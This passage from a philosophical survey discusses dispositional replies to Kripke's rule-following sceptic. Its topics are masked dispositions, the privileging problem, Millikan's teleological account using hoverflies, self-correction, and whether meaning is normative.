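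Kittle suggests a different test, based on two features of dispositions. First, a full description of a disposition must say in what circumstances it shows itself. A metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, but not when dropped in a kitchen. Second, some dispositions are stronger than others. A soluble tablet dissolves almost every time it is put in water, while an irascible man may get angry only half the times someone provokes him.

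Suppose that, to count as disposed to do M, a thing has to do M in at least a proportion p of the relevant cases. To count as disposed to do something incompatible with M, it has to do that in at least a proportion q of the same cases. It can have both dispositions only if

p + q ≤ 1

If a bird must fly in 90 percent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in those circumstances only if falling in 10 percent of cases or fewer is enough. This is why it sounds absurd to say that healthy birds are disposed to fall. Scoring in football is harder, and Kittle suggests that a player might count as disposed to score if he does so 30 percent of the time, and as disposed to drop the ball if he does so 20 percent of the time. Both can be true of the young Clarke, and his disposition to drop the ball can then mask his disposition to score.

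Kittle's test gives sensible results for ordinary slips in arithmetic. A speaker who gives the right answer to sums like 189 + 277 nineteen times out of twenty can have a strong disposition to give the sum and a weak one to forget a carry. Both dispositions are intrinsic and may last all her life. Schlosser makes a similar reply to Handfield and Bird. The enchantment would save the glass from every blow, but a lapse of attention does not spoil every sum.

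But the test doesn't help with the adder who never carries. She always answers 28 to 19 + 19, so in her usual circumstances she never shows a disposition to answer 38. If she carries only when a teacher stands over her, then by Kittle's test she can have both dispositions, but the test doesn't determine which one fixes what she means.

Schlosser also points out that dispositions can manifest in part. A sugar cube may dissolve halfway, and a fragile glass may crack without breaking. Adding consists of many steps, so someone who forgets one carry still does most of what addition requires. The speaker who answers 456 to 189 + 277 gets the 4 and the final 6 right and remembers the other carry. This describes her mistake reasonably well, but the adder who never carries also gets most of the steps right by the standard of addition, and every step right by the standard of ⊞, the function that leaves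 out carrying. We can count her answers as partly manifesting a disposition to add only if we have already decided that she has one.

### Opposite dispositions and contrary rules

Handfield and Bird then grant, for the sake of argument, that an object can keep a disposition despite a lasting intrinsic obstacle. Lewis accepted this. He thought that one property of a glass with built-in protection could dispose it to break when struck, while another property disposed it not to.

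Handfield and Bird think this leads to trouble when we apply it to Saul. He is disposed to wither and decay within 200 years. Some pairs of numbers are so large that adding them would take at least 200 years. If he is also disposed to give their sum, he has two dispositions that he could not possibly manifest together. Suppose we accept this. The simplest way for a dispositionalist to connect dispositions with rules is as follows:

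A speaker possesses a rule if and only if she has a disposition to respond in conformity with that rule.

Suppose Saul answers 456 to 189 + 277 because of a lasting weakness of memory. Martin and Heil can say that he is disposed to answer 466, but his weak memory also disposes him to answer 456. By the principle just stated, he has both the rule for addition and a deviant rule on which 456 is correct, and he seems to be following both at once. His tendency to daydream and his inability to take in long numbers give him further dispositions, each fitting another rule.

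This is a strong argument because it does not depend on disputed judgements about enchanted glasses. If the disposition to add is absent, Saul does not mean addition. If it is present, so are many others, and the theorist has to explain why the disposition to add fixes what Saul means. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. Schlosser replies by rejecting the principle, since someone can conform to a rule without following it. For example, a new employee who habitually answers e-mails within two days may not know that the company requires it. Schlosser would say that Saul conforms to the deviant rule only by accident, because he learned to add and never learned that rule. This reply appeals to how Saul acquired his dispositions, so it needs more than the claim that one of them was blocked.

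### Does one part of the speaker carry the rule?

Martin and Heil distinguish between a person's overall condition and its components. This suggests that the disposition to add might belong to some part of Saul's nervous system, with the obstacles elsewhere. Handfield and Bird illustrate the proposal with a pocket calculator that has a ten-digit display and an equally limited memory. The calculator cannot add longer numbers, but we would not attribute this limit to the processor, which does the adding. To extend the calculator's range, an engineer would replace the display and memory and keep the processor. If some part of Saul's brain worked like the processor, his poor memory would be outside that part, just as the sorcerer is outside the glass, and could therefore mask that part's disposition to add.

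Handfield and Bird think some version of this idea may be illuminating, but they see three problems with it. One is that the part of the brain that adds is living tissue and will decay, so if a sum takes longer than that tissue can last, the obstacle is once again inside the thing that has the disposition. This seems right about enormous numbers, but it has little bearing on everyday mistakes, since Saul's brain cells will last long enough to add 189 and 277.

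Their next objection is about what the component is disposed to do. A whole person answers questions and does sums silently in their head, but a group of neurons does neither. It may not do anything resembling the addition of long numbers either. Combining single-column steps into the sum of two long numbers requires keeping track of the column and the carry. That takes memory, which the theorist wanted to leave out. This is close to the combination problem that Podlaskowski raised, and it affects short sums as well as long ones, because forgetting to carry is a failure of memory.

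Finally, Handfield and Bird argue that the proposal only moves the privileging problem. The processor together with its memory would give a different rule from the processor alone, so the theorist has to explain why the processor alone should determine which rule the whole calculator follows. As with Stabler's wire, a designer's intentions could settle this for the calculator but not for Saul.

The theorist could try to separate properties instead of physical parts. Perhaps Saul adds because of how his neurons are arranged, and an artificial device that never decayed could have the same arrangement. But Saul also has the more inclusive property of having that arrangement in decaying tissue. That property fits a different rule, which is to give the sum when the numbers are small or moderately large, and otherwise to get sick and die. The rule is absurd, but Handfield and Bird argue that nobody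 has given a principled reason to choose the arrangement alone over the more inclusive property.

They accept that such a reason may exist. They think it plausible that neuropsychologists will one day answer questions like this, and they note that anyone who divides the mind into modules has to justify the divisions in a similar way. They object that Martin and Heil, and other defenders of dispositional accounts, had not begun to offer such a justification.

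### Which mistakes are blocked dispositions?

Martin and Heil's strategy works best for mistakes with an outside cause. Someone who forgets to carry because of a loud noise is like a wrapped glass, and we have no more reason to deny that she is disposed to add than to deny that the glass is fragile. The strategy also works for drunkenness and ordinary lapses of attention, if we accept either Fara's distinction or Kittle's test. Warren's account sets aside the same mistakes, but Martin and Heil add an explanation of how a speaker can keep her disposition to give the right answer while giving the wrong one.

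The strategy does not work for the adder who never carries, unless she has another disposition that shows she means addition, such as a readiness to accept the result of counting. It also has trouble with false beliefs. Neil calls currawongs "magpies" because he has a false belief about what magpies look like. He would stop if somebody corrected him, so we could call the belief a mask, but it is an obstacle to using "magpie" correctly only if the word does not apply to currawongs. If the word applied to both birds, the belief would help him use it correctly, and a field guide that changed his mind would be the obstacle.

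Enormous sums are the hardest case for Martin and Heil, because the obstacles to giving the answer are intrinsic, permanent and completely reliable. Schlosser replies, much as Warren does, that the ability to add is built out of separate steps, so it is enough that a speaker can begin any sum correctly. This may be the best reply, but it replaces Martin and Heil's strategy instead of defending it. Their strategy credits the speaker with a blocked disposition to give the answer, while Schlosser's credits her only with dispositions to take the steps, which she regularly shows.

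## What singles out the dispositions that fix meaning?

Someone who says 125 when she is alert and asked for 68 + 57 may forget to carry when she is in a hurry, and say 115. Late at night she may lose her place and say something else. She has all these dispositions at once, just as a person can be disposed to grant a favour if asked politely and to refuse it if asked rudely. Each set of responses fits some function. Her alert answers fit addition, and her hurried answers may fit ⊞, the function that leaves out carrying. A dispositionalist who says that her alert answers fix what she means by "+" has to explain why her hurried ones do not.

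The privileging problem arises whenever a speaker would answer the same question differently in different conditions. Handfield and Bird reached it through the narrower case in which one disposition prevents another from manifesting.

### Guardo's privilege argument

Guardo turns the problem into an argument against Warren, who holds that a speaker's general and stable dispositions in normal situations fix what she means. The argument has three steps:

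1. Warren assumes that only these dispositions fix meaning, although speakers have many others.
2. This assumption needs a justification.
3. No justification is available.

The argument applies even if Warren's conditions pick out addition for every ordinary speaker. Guardo says this would show only that, if Warren has found the right dispositions, we are not hopelessly wrong about how to use our words. It would not show that he has found them. Even a philosopher willing to conclude that "+" means some odd function would have to explain why one set of dispositions fixes its meaning. Reiland suggests that this question may be the real source of the error objection.

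Guardo defends this demand against the objection that it is unfair because nobody asks chemists to justify "privileging" H₂O when they say what water is. Chemists do meet a demand of this kind, Guardo replies, since the structure of H₂O explains why water freezes at 0°C and becomes less dense as it freezes. Similarly, neuroscientists who locate general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex can cite brain scans and patients with brain damage. A dispositionalist should therefore explain the known features of reference, such as the fact that if "+" refers to addition, then 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57. "Correct" here means only that someone who cares about mathematical truth ought to say 125, a sense that dispositionalists also accept.

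The simplest reply, that Warren's dispositions fix meaning because they produce the right answers, is circular in the same way as defining optimal conditions to be those without mistakes.

A dispositionalist could instead appeal to how a speaker would be disposed to answer under ideal conditions. Guardo thinks these dispositions would have to match addition and also depend on what the speaker is actually like. The second requirement excludes what she would say with a vastly larger brain, as Boghossian argued. Giving her only a long life and endless paper meets that requirement, but she may still make mistakes that more paper wouldn't prevent. If a third set of conditions met both requirements, we would still need a reason to prefer it to a long life and endless paper. The only apparent reason is that the resulting dispositions match addition, and appealing to that would be circular.

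The last reply that Guardo considers appeals to standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. To cover long sums, the theorist also has to count a speaker's dispositions to add the separate columns, which Warren says together form a composite disposition to give the sum. Guardo compares this to owning the bricks for a house that nobody has built. If the speaker would complete some long sum and get it wrong, it is unclear why her column dispositions should count for more than her disposition to give that wrong answer. Warren could answer that the column dispositions are no less real, since the speaker shows them whenever she adds, but that does not explain why they should take priority.

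A reviewer of the paper suggested explaining correctness in two stages. Physicists first explain heat by the motion of molecules, then use facts about heat and skin to explain why we shouldn't put a hand in boiling water. Warren could likewise first explain reference by dispositions, then use what a speaker's words refer to, and her wish to speak truly, to explain what she ought to say. Guardo objects that reference, unlike heat, already consists in facts about correct use. On his view, "red" refers to red things because it is correct to call them "red", so there is no earlier stage for dispositions to explain.

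The two sides disagree mainly about whether dispositions have to explain correctness directly. If Guardo is right that they do, it is hard to see how they could. But a dispositionalist can reasonably reply that a word's reference explains its correct use, not the reverse. She then needs a reason to privilege some dispositions over others without mentioning correctness. Horwich's use theory suggests privileging those that explain the rest of a speaker's use. For example, a good adder's disposition to carry, together with haste, explains why she sometimes forgets to, but her hurried answers do not explain her careful ones in the same way. This seems a fair answer for ordinary speakers, but it does not help with the adder who never carries, since her habit of leaving out the carry explains all her column sums.

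### The same sum asked twice

Although Kripke's example concerns a sum that the speaker has never done, Guardo (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* that her past answers don't settle even the sums she has done. Kripke says something similar in a footnote. He imagines having thought of every sum in the addition table and told himself to reply 125 whenever anyone asks for 68 + 57, but the sceptic can still ask what that instruction meant.

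Suppose the speaker answered 125 to 68 + 57 on Monday, and someone asks her again on Tuesday. Guardo uses a function called "grus", or gruaddition, whose values change over time. If the change comes at midnight on Monday, then

x grus y = x + y, until midnight on Monday

x grus y = 5, after that

If she meant addition on Monday, 125 is the right answer on both days. If she meant gruaddition, she was right to say 125 on Monday but should say 5 on Tuesday. Her answer on Monday fits both functions. Even if people had answered every possible sum by Monday night, all their answers would fit gruaddition as well as addition. Each answer shows a disposition at work. Guardo concludes that if the full set of answers cannot distinguish the two functions, the dispositions that produced them cannot either.

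The natural reply is that on Monday she was already disposed to say 125 if asked on Tuesday. Guardo answers with a dilemma about whether dispositions carry a temporal qualification, which would make the date part of the stimulus:

- If they do not, then on Monday she was disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but had no separate disposition for Tuesday. Her dispositions then have too little structure to exclude gruaddition.
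- If they do, then on Monday she was in a state that referred to Tuesday. The sceptic can ask what made it refer to Tuesday and not to some other day, so the theorist has assumed the kind of fact that needed explaining.

Guardo thinks dispositions probably have no temporal qualification, but leaves the question to neuroscience.

The second half of the dilemma is weak. Blackburn's glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it today or next week, and nobody thinks it contains a representation of next week. We use the date to say when the blow would come. In the same way, it can be true on Monday that the speaker would say 125 on Tuesday simply because nothing in her brain will change overnight. Guardo could reply that this shows only that she will have the disposition on Tuesday, not that she already has one for Tuesday.

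But then the first half is open to question too. A person who meant gruaddition would need to know the date to answer, and this speaker answers without checking it. Jackman made a similar point about people who change the last digit of an enormous numeral without finding out how long it is. The sceptic can reply that she is mistaken not to check the date. But the sceptic is then objecting that we have no reason to let her habit of ignoring the date fix what she means, which is the privileging problem again, and no longer that her dispositions lack structure.

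### What the mechanism is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in this. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) uses this idea to explain rule-following. On this account, meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, and our most basic purposes are biological. A mechanism's purpose is to do whatever explains why earlier mechanisms of its kind survived and spread.

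Millikan illustrates this with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly towards the female but sets a course to intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land found that his turn depends on the image moving across his retina:

turn = angle of the image − (its angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The fly almost certainly doesn't represent this rule, but conforming to it is his purpose because that is how his ancestors caught females. He is also disposed to chase pebbles and distant birds, but chasing them didn't help the mechanism spread.

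A blind or crippled hoverfly has the same purpose, although he has no disposition to conform to the rule. So Millikan is not strictly a dispositionalist, and she agrees with Kripke that dispositions alone do not set a standard. A dispositionalist could still use her idea by privileging the dispositions that a mechanism exists to produce. This would also give Guardo the kind of explanation that Warren does not supply, since a creature can fail to achieve its purpose. Guardo expects the privilege argument to also work against evolutionary theories like Millikan's, but does not explain how.

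The theory deals well with some mistakes that trouble Warren. When the hoverfly chases a bird, he follows the rule about his retina but fails to catch a female, which is the further purpose the rule serves. Likewise, someone who calls a cow "horse" on a dark night may be using her eyes exactly as she learned to, but still fail in the purpose of calling only horses "horse". She can have that purpose however often she fails, just as the purpose of a sperm is to reach an egg although very few do.

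Nobody evolved to use the sign "+", so Millikan also needs learned purposes. A rat that falls ill soon after eating something will avoid anything with the same taste. If it falls ill after eating soap, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before and an infection caused the illness. Similarly, a person's inborn ways of learning, combined with lessons in arithmetic, could give her the purpose of adding. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover how these ways of learning work. Until they do, it is unclear what the theory implies about the adder who never carries. If she had the usual lessons but didn't take them in, perhaps her purpose is still to add. But if she missed the lesson on carrying, she may have acquired the purpose of following ⊞ from what she did learn, just as the rat acquired its purpose by bad luck.

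Millikan tests the theory on a rival rule modelled on quaddition. Suppose that no male hoverfly has ever seen a female whose image crossed his retina clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Under the "quoverfly rule", he does nothing at those speeds and turns as usual at all others. This rule fits every successful chase in history. Millikan answers that conforming to it does not explain why the fly's ancestors succeeded, because the exception adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of the fur lining, and its colour adds nothing to that explanation.

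The answer is the same if hoverflies have a blind spot at those speeds and so are disposed to do nothing. Doing nothing never helped an ancestor to mate, so it is not part of the fly's purpose. A purpose can therefore differ from even a universal disposition, which Warren's account does not allow.

The case without the blind spot is harder. The ancestors succeeded because of what they did at the speeds they encountered. The ordinary rule also covers speeds they never encountered, so it goes beyond what they did, just as the quoverfly rule does. To prefer the ordinary rule, Millikan has to say that it is objectively simpler. The paper explicitly assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it.

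The redefined quaddition raises the same difficulty, which is why Boghossian doubted that natural selection could distinguish it from addition. Millikan can say that both quaddition and gruaddition contain an idle exception. But this reply depends on adding being more natural than quadding, and David Lewis drew the same conclusion from that premise without any biology. On Lewis's view, as Reiland explains it, the best theory of what someone thinks attributes to her the most natural properties that fit the evidence.

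In Millikan's theory, history accounts for mistakes and naturalness excludes quaddition. This is a good combination for anyone who believes in natural properties, but it gives a sceptic who doubts them no reason to change their mind. In a footnote, Millikan considers readers who still ask how we know that we don't mean quus by "plus". Millikan replies that if we did, we would still speak truly when we said "we all mean plus", because "plus" in that sentence would also mean quus. This explains why our reports of what we mean are true, but not what makes them reports about addition.

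### Correcting oneself

Perhaps the theorist doesn't have to choose which dispositions fix meaning, because speakers rank their own responses. A speaker who has written 115 in a hurry looks again, crosses it out and writes 125, but she would not normally replace a careful 125 with a hurried 115. A dispositionalist could say that the dispositions she uses to correct the others are the ones that fix what she means.

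According to *نقد هريچ بر تعبير كريپكي از مفهوم پيروي از قاعده* ("Horwich's criticism of Kripke's interpretation of rule-following") (مثمر, 2018), Horwich introduces a "self-correction disposition" to answer a version of the normativity objection. مثمر argues that Horwich's reasons are not enough to defeat the objection.

Millikan rejects the proposal because people are also disposed to miscorrect themselves, for instance when they add long columns of figures. A tired speaker may cross out the right answer, 125, and write 115. If every replacement counts as a correction, she has corrected herself. If only the replacements she makes when alert count, we need to know why alertness matters, which was the original question. Choosing the answer she would settle on after any number of checks is just a return to Warren's stable answers, which give the wrong result for the adder who never carries.

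Replacing an answer also differs from correcting it. A diner who changes her order from soup to salad has replaced one response with another, but ordering soup was not a mistake. The speaker who crosses out 115 thinks it was the wrong answer to the question. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, gives the example of a chess player who tries to castle but moves the king only one square, when castling requires two. Wright points out that we can call the move incorrect only if we see it as an attempt to follow the rule for castling. Without that attempt, it could be an ordinary king move. Similarly, 115 is a mistake only if the speaker was trying to add. "Correct" therefore already seems to be a semantic notion, since correcting an answer means bringing it into line with what the question meant.

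A dispositionalist can try to describe the difference without using the word. After crossing out 115, the speaker looks for the step where she went wrong and reworks any later calculation that relied on it. She does this even if she would have preferred the first answer, say because it made her bill smaller. The diner does none of this. We can observe this difference in their dispositions without first knowing what either of them means, and it is good evidence that the speaker treats some of her answers as mistakes.

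A speaker's disposition to correct herself does not yet settle which of her answers are mistakes. The adder who never carries may give up her answer of 28 after counting the marbles. Another speaker might trust her column addition and recount the marbles, sure that she has miscounted. Both treat one of their results as a mistake and look for the faulty step. We would already need to know what the second speaker means by "+" to say that she is correcting the wrong result rather than following a different rule.

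## Can a disposition justify an answer, or only predict it?

Kripke's normativity objection would still apply even if a dispositionalist could say exactly which dispositions fix what a speaker means by "+", and those dispositions matched addition for every pair of numbers.

The dispositionalist says that a speaker who means addition by "+" will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke says that she should answer 125 if she intends to use "+" as she meant it in the past. She might miscalculate, but then she has failed to do what she intended. He concludes: "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." A normative claim is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do, while a descriptive claim is only about what happens.

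The "should" in the claim that a speaker should answer 125 to "68 + 57" concerns what the speaker means by "+", not arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 125 is arithmetically correct because it is the sum, but it is metalinguistically correct only because the speaker means addition by "+".

Elsewhere Kripke says that what the speaker meant must somehow contain directions for her answer, and that the answer must not pop out of her like a jack-in-the-box. Commentators have found at least four demands in these remarks:

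- a speaker who means addition ought to answer 125;
- what she means guides her to that answer;
- she can cite what she meant to justify it;
- she knows what she means without studying her own behaviour.

### A prediction without a reason

A hypnotist has arranged that Nora will say "125" the next time anyone asks her for 68 + 57. His suggestions never fail, and he has told her about this one. She has not worked out the sum, and for all she knows he picked the number at random. She is certain what she will say but has no reason to think it is correct.

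If the hypnotist had picked 115, the subject would be just as certain that she was going to say 115. So her certainty gives her no reason to think that either answer is right. When she adds the columns with a pencil and gets 125, she has a reason to say 125, although her prediction has not changed.

Most of us are just as sure that we would say 125, but only because we have added the numbers and believe that 125 is the answer. Kripke objects that dispositionalists try to reason in the opposite direction, from what a speaker would say to what she should say.

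Nora's case shows that an answer isn't right merely because the speaker is going to give it, but it does not refute dispositional accounts. No dispositionalist thinks that one implanted response amounts to meaning addition, and Warren would exclude it because the hypnotist is interfering with Nora's mind. On these accounts, what she means depends on how she would answer a great many sums without interference. The dispositionalist still has to explain why she ought to give, or has reason to give, an answer that fits the whole pattern of her dispositions.

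### Does meaning something create an obligation?

We naturally think of meaning in "contractual" terms, according to McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*. Someone who learns what a word means takes on an obligation to use it in certain ways. On this reading of Kripke, the argument against dispositions is as follows:

1. If Nora means addition by "+", she ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57.
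2. No fact about how she is disposed to answer implies that she ought to answer in any particular way.
3. So meaning addition does not consist in how she is disposed to answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* calls the best-known defence of the first premise the simple argument. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply the word to something if and only if that thing is green. Defenders infer that she ought to apply the word to something if and only if that thing is green.

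The claim that a speaker ought to apply "green" to every green thing, or to answer every possible sum, is too strong if taken literally, because nobody could do either. Daniel Whiting therefore suggests replacing "ought" with "may", so that a speaker may apply "green" to green things but to nothing else.

Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi reject the inference from "correct" to "ought". They hold that "correct" can simply sort uses of a word into two kinds, such as the true and the false. If a speaker applies "green" to a red object, she has said something false, but it does not follow that she ought not to have said it. Hattiangadi adds that a speaker who doesn't want to speak truly has no obligation to apply "green" only to green things, for example when neither she nor her audience cares whether she does. On this view, any "ought" comes from wanting to speak truly or to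 communicate, not from meaning. Similarly, if it is raining and I want to stay dry, I ought to take an umbrella, but that does not make rain normative.

Whiting replies that the careless speaker still violates a semantic obligation, but a minor one that other obligations can override, as when a speaker has good reason to lie. Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing, because a speaker who deliberately misapplies a word does so because of what she means by it. A liar who calls a red light "green", for example, needs the word to mean green. But Verheggen also thinks that meaning differs from the weather. What meaning requires of a speaker depends on what she wants, but it always requires something of her if she intends to say anything meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, since a speaker might want to say something meaningful without caring whether it is correct,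 as the liar seems to.

Defenders of normativity can also say that truth is the wrong standard. According to *Normativity and correctness* (2008), Hattiangadi wrongly takes them to believe that speaking truthfully is necessary for speaking meaningfully. Some of them appeal instead to using a word in accordance with its meaning. Someone who mistakes a red apple for a green one and calls it "green" says something false but uses the right word for what she believes. "Red" would have been true but the wrong word. This distinction is real, but the new "ought" also seems to depend on a wish, since she ought to say "green" because she wants to express her belief.

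Kripke himself says that the speaker should answer 125 if she intends to accord with her past meaning. This conditional fits Hattiangadi's view better than the claim that meaning obliges her whatever she intends.

Paul Horwich's reply is that facts with normative consequences need not themselves be normative. If a child is drowning, a swimmer nearby ought to help, but drowning consists in facts about water and lungs. A dispositionalist can explain what Nora ought to say in a similar way:

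- Nora's dispositions make it the case that "+" stands for addition.
- So 125 is the only true answer to "68 + 57 = ?".
- Nora wants to give the true answer.
- So she ought to answer 125.

The "ought" comes from the third line, so the dispositionalist does not have to find it in Nora's dispositions. Someone who believes in a general duty to speak truly could replace her wish with that duty.

This gives a good answer to the argument from obligation. If its first premise means that Nora ought to answer 125 even if she has no wish or duty to speak truly, we have no good reason to accept it. If the premise assumes such a wish or duty, the second premise must assume it too, and is then false, provided that her dispositions determine which answer is true. Souza Filho, in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning*, also finds the simple argument flawed and concludes that the normativity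 of meaning does not threaten naturalistic accounts.

The sceptic can still attack the first line of Nora's derivation. A dispositionalist needs a principle that takes us from a speaker's dispositions to what she means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sceptic will ask why this principle should assign Nora addition when another would assign her quaddition from the same dispositions. That is a serious question, but it concerns whether dispositions determine a meaning at all, and it doesn't depend on the claim that meaning is normative.

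### Does what we mean guide us?

Kripke often says that without a fact about what she meant, a speaker would be answering blindly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Kusch takes this to mean that the state of meaning addition must guide and instruct her, and must justify both her answer and the way she usually reaches it.

Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, gives a reason to think that dispositions cannot do this. Wright says that understanding a word is more like an ability than a disposition. It is roughly the ability to suit one's use of the word to certain constraints, which is more than behaving in a way that happens to satisfy them. The argument is:

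1. Someone who means addition by "+" suits her answers to a rule.
2. A disposition to give sums ensures only that her answers fit the rule.
3. So meaning addition does not consist in having that disposition.

Nora's hypnotic answer fits the rule for addition, but the rule plays no part in producing it. When she works through the columns, she makes her answer conform to the rule. If nothing interferes, a competent adder will give the answers her understanding requires, but Wright thinks we should still distinguish the answers she gives from the answers it requires.

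The best reply comes from Wright's own later work. Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, starts with a chess player who wonders whether she may castle, a move that involves her king and a rook. She can reason as follows:

- Rule: if neither piece has moved, the squares between them are empty and the king would not cross an attacked square, I may castle.
- Premise: those conditions hold now.
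- Conclusion: I may castle now.

A chess player who works out that she may castle is clearly guided by a rule. She knows the rule, recognises that its conditions hold and draws the conclusion. She can recognise that the squares between king and rook are empty without knowing anything about castling.

Wright then tries to describe the use of "red" in the same way. The rule would have to say that it is correct to call a thing "red" if it meets a certain condition, but the only condition that seems to fit is that the thing is red. To be guided by this rule, a speaker would have to apply the concept of red before she could use the word. Yet Wright thinks that having a basic concept like this one consists in being able to use the word competently. In these cases nothing guides the speaker as the castling rule guides the chess player. She follows the rule "blindly", as Wittgenstein put it, because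 she has no prior judgement to guide her. This is different from answering quickly, since a good chess player may castle without stopping to think and still be able to give her reasons.

Justifications for sums also seem to run out. Nora can explain the 5 in 125 by saying that 8 and 7 make 15, so she wrote 5 and carried 1. If we ask why 8 and 7 make 15, she may count on from 8. If we ask why "fifteen" comes after "fourteen", she will probably have no further rule to consult. If guidance required an instruction at every step, nobody would mean anything by "+", whatever meaning consists in. So if the premise that speakers fit their answers to rules requires an instruction at every step, it is false and gives us no reason to prefer another account to the dispositional one.

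A weaker version of the premise still holds. Wright thinks that calling something "red" is the act of a rational being who uses the word intentionally and is willing to accept correction, rather than a mere reflex. A parrot trained to say "red" at the sight of tomatoes is not doing this. A reductive dispositionalist therefore has to explain the difference between Nora and the parrot without taking Nora's intentions for granted.

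Some philosophers think Wright gives up guidance too easily. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen reports Olivia Sultanescu's reply that a speaker can justify even a basic use of a word, but only from "inside" a commitment to the rule. For example, she might say that she called the tomato "red" because it is red. This kind of justification doesn't help a reductive dispositionalist, who has to explain what it is to be committed to the rule.

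### "I was always going to say 125"

Even if guidance comes to an end, Kripke thinks that a speaker should be able to defend her answer. He says that the dispositional account misunderstands the sceptic's problem, which is to find a past fact that justifies what she says now. This gives another argument:

1. If Nora meant addition by "+", she can cite what she meant to justify answering 125.
2. She cannot justify answering 125 by citing the fact that she was disposed to say it.
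3. So what she meant was not a fact about her dispositions.

The second premise sounds right in the case of the hypnotist. It also fits simpler dispositions, since a glass's fragility helps explain why it broke but was not a reason for it to break.

Yet most people would answer the sceptic by citing a disposition. They would say that nobody had asked them for 68 + 57 before, but if anyone had, they would have said 125 and not 5, so they obviously didn't mean quaddition. Jackman calls this the naive response and thinks it is a good one. In Jackman's view, Kripke goes wrong by treating it as a theory, when the ordinary speaker is only giving evidence that she meant addition. Kripke's objections target the theory that meaning consists in dispositions, and someone can give the naive response without accepting that theory.

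On Jackman's holistic alternative, an interpreter considers a speaker's use of all her words together. The interpreter starts with everything the speaker accepts as true, or would accept, and looks for the meanings that make the best sense of the whole. Some philosophers think the best interpretation makes as many of her beliefs true as possible, while others think it makes her as rational as possible. On any version, each disposition is some evidence of what she means, but none is infallible.

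Someone might be disposed to call a raccoon a "cat" when she sees it far away in poor light. This disposition conflicts with her firmer disposition to call it a "raccoon" when she gets closer, and with her belief that cats do not turn into raccoons when the light improves. So the disposition to call it a "cat" is a disposition to make a mistake.

Jackman suspects that Kripke was thinking of tests that ask which number comes next in a series such as 1, 4, 7, 10, 13. The numbers given in such a series cannot be wrong, which can suggest that only something that cannot be wrong could justify how we go on. Our past uses of words differ from these numbers because some of them were mistaken. If the possibility of error made dispositions irrelevant to meaning, it would make past use irrelevant too. The sceptic could then say that by "plus" we always meant "fuss", a function that gives 0 for every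 pair of numbers, and that all our answers so far have been mistakes. Kripke's sceptic never goes this far, because he accepts that what we meant has to fit our past answers.

Jackman sees no good reason for Kripke's demand that a justified answer must follow from instructions. On his account, Nora can show that 125 was not a guess just by showing that it fits best with the rest of her use. If the sceptic thinks that 125 was a mistake, he has to find a more deeply entrenched disposition that conflicts with it. If he found enough of these, he would have shown that she meant quaddition, not that there was no fact about what she meant.

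The hypnotist's prediction left out how the answer fits with Nora's other dispositions. The predictions "I will say 125" and "I will say 115" are equally certain, but 125 fits better with how she carries, counts marbles and subtracts. For example, she would get 68 if she took 57 from 125, but 58 if she took 57 from 115. If she knows these things about herself, she has a reason to trust 125 rather than 115. So although a single disposition cannot justify an answer, all of her dispositions together might.

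Kripke would probably want more. According to Verheggen, Gary Ebbs reads him as requiring that the facts that fix a sentence's meaning both be independent of the speaker's assertion of it and constitute her grasp of what would make it true. Nora's other dispositions are independent of her saying 125, but it is harder to see them as her grasp of addition. Still, Ebbs criticises the requirement, and the sceptic has not shown that ordinary justification must meet it.

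Jackman's view is less help to dispositionalism as a theory. He accepts that the standard arguments defeat theories that identify meaning with a special set of dispositions. Holism may also not be reductive. Quine's version starts with a speaker's assent to sentences, which he describes in terms of behaviour, but Donald Davidson's starts with the speaker holding sentences true, an attitude that arguably already involves meaning.

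### Do we know what we mean by knowing our dispositions?

Kripke asks sarcastically whether he should justify his answer by investigating the past physiology of his brain. Ordinarily a speaker knows what she means without working it out from evidence, and philosophers call such knowledge non-inferential. Andrea Guardo thinks the real point of the normativity objection is that knowledge of what one means is non-inferential.

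The fullest statement of the argument is by Guardo, in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*. Slightly simplified, it has three premises, two intermediate steps and a conclusion:

1. Premise: on any dispositional account, a speaker's dispositions determine the conditions for using a sentence correctly, and these include some dispositions that have never manifested.
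2. Premise: something can determine those conditions only if it can motivate her use of the sentence.
3. So it can determine them only if she can know it non-inferentially.
4. So dispositional accounts imply that speakers can have non-inferential knowledge of dispositions that have never manifested.
5. Premise: speakers cannot have such knowledge.
6. So dispositional accounts of meaning fail.

Guardo supports the third premise by considering two ways a speaker might know about her past dispositions. She might know what state her brain was in, but nobody keeps track of that. Or she might remember how she responded to a question, but she can learn from this only about dispositions that manifested.

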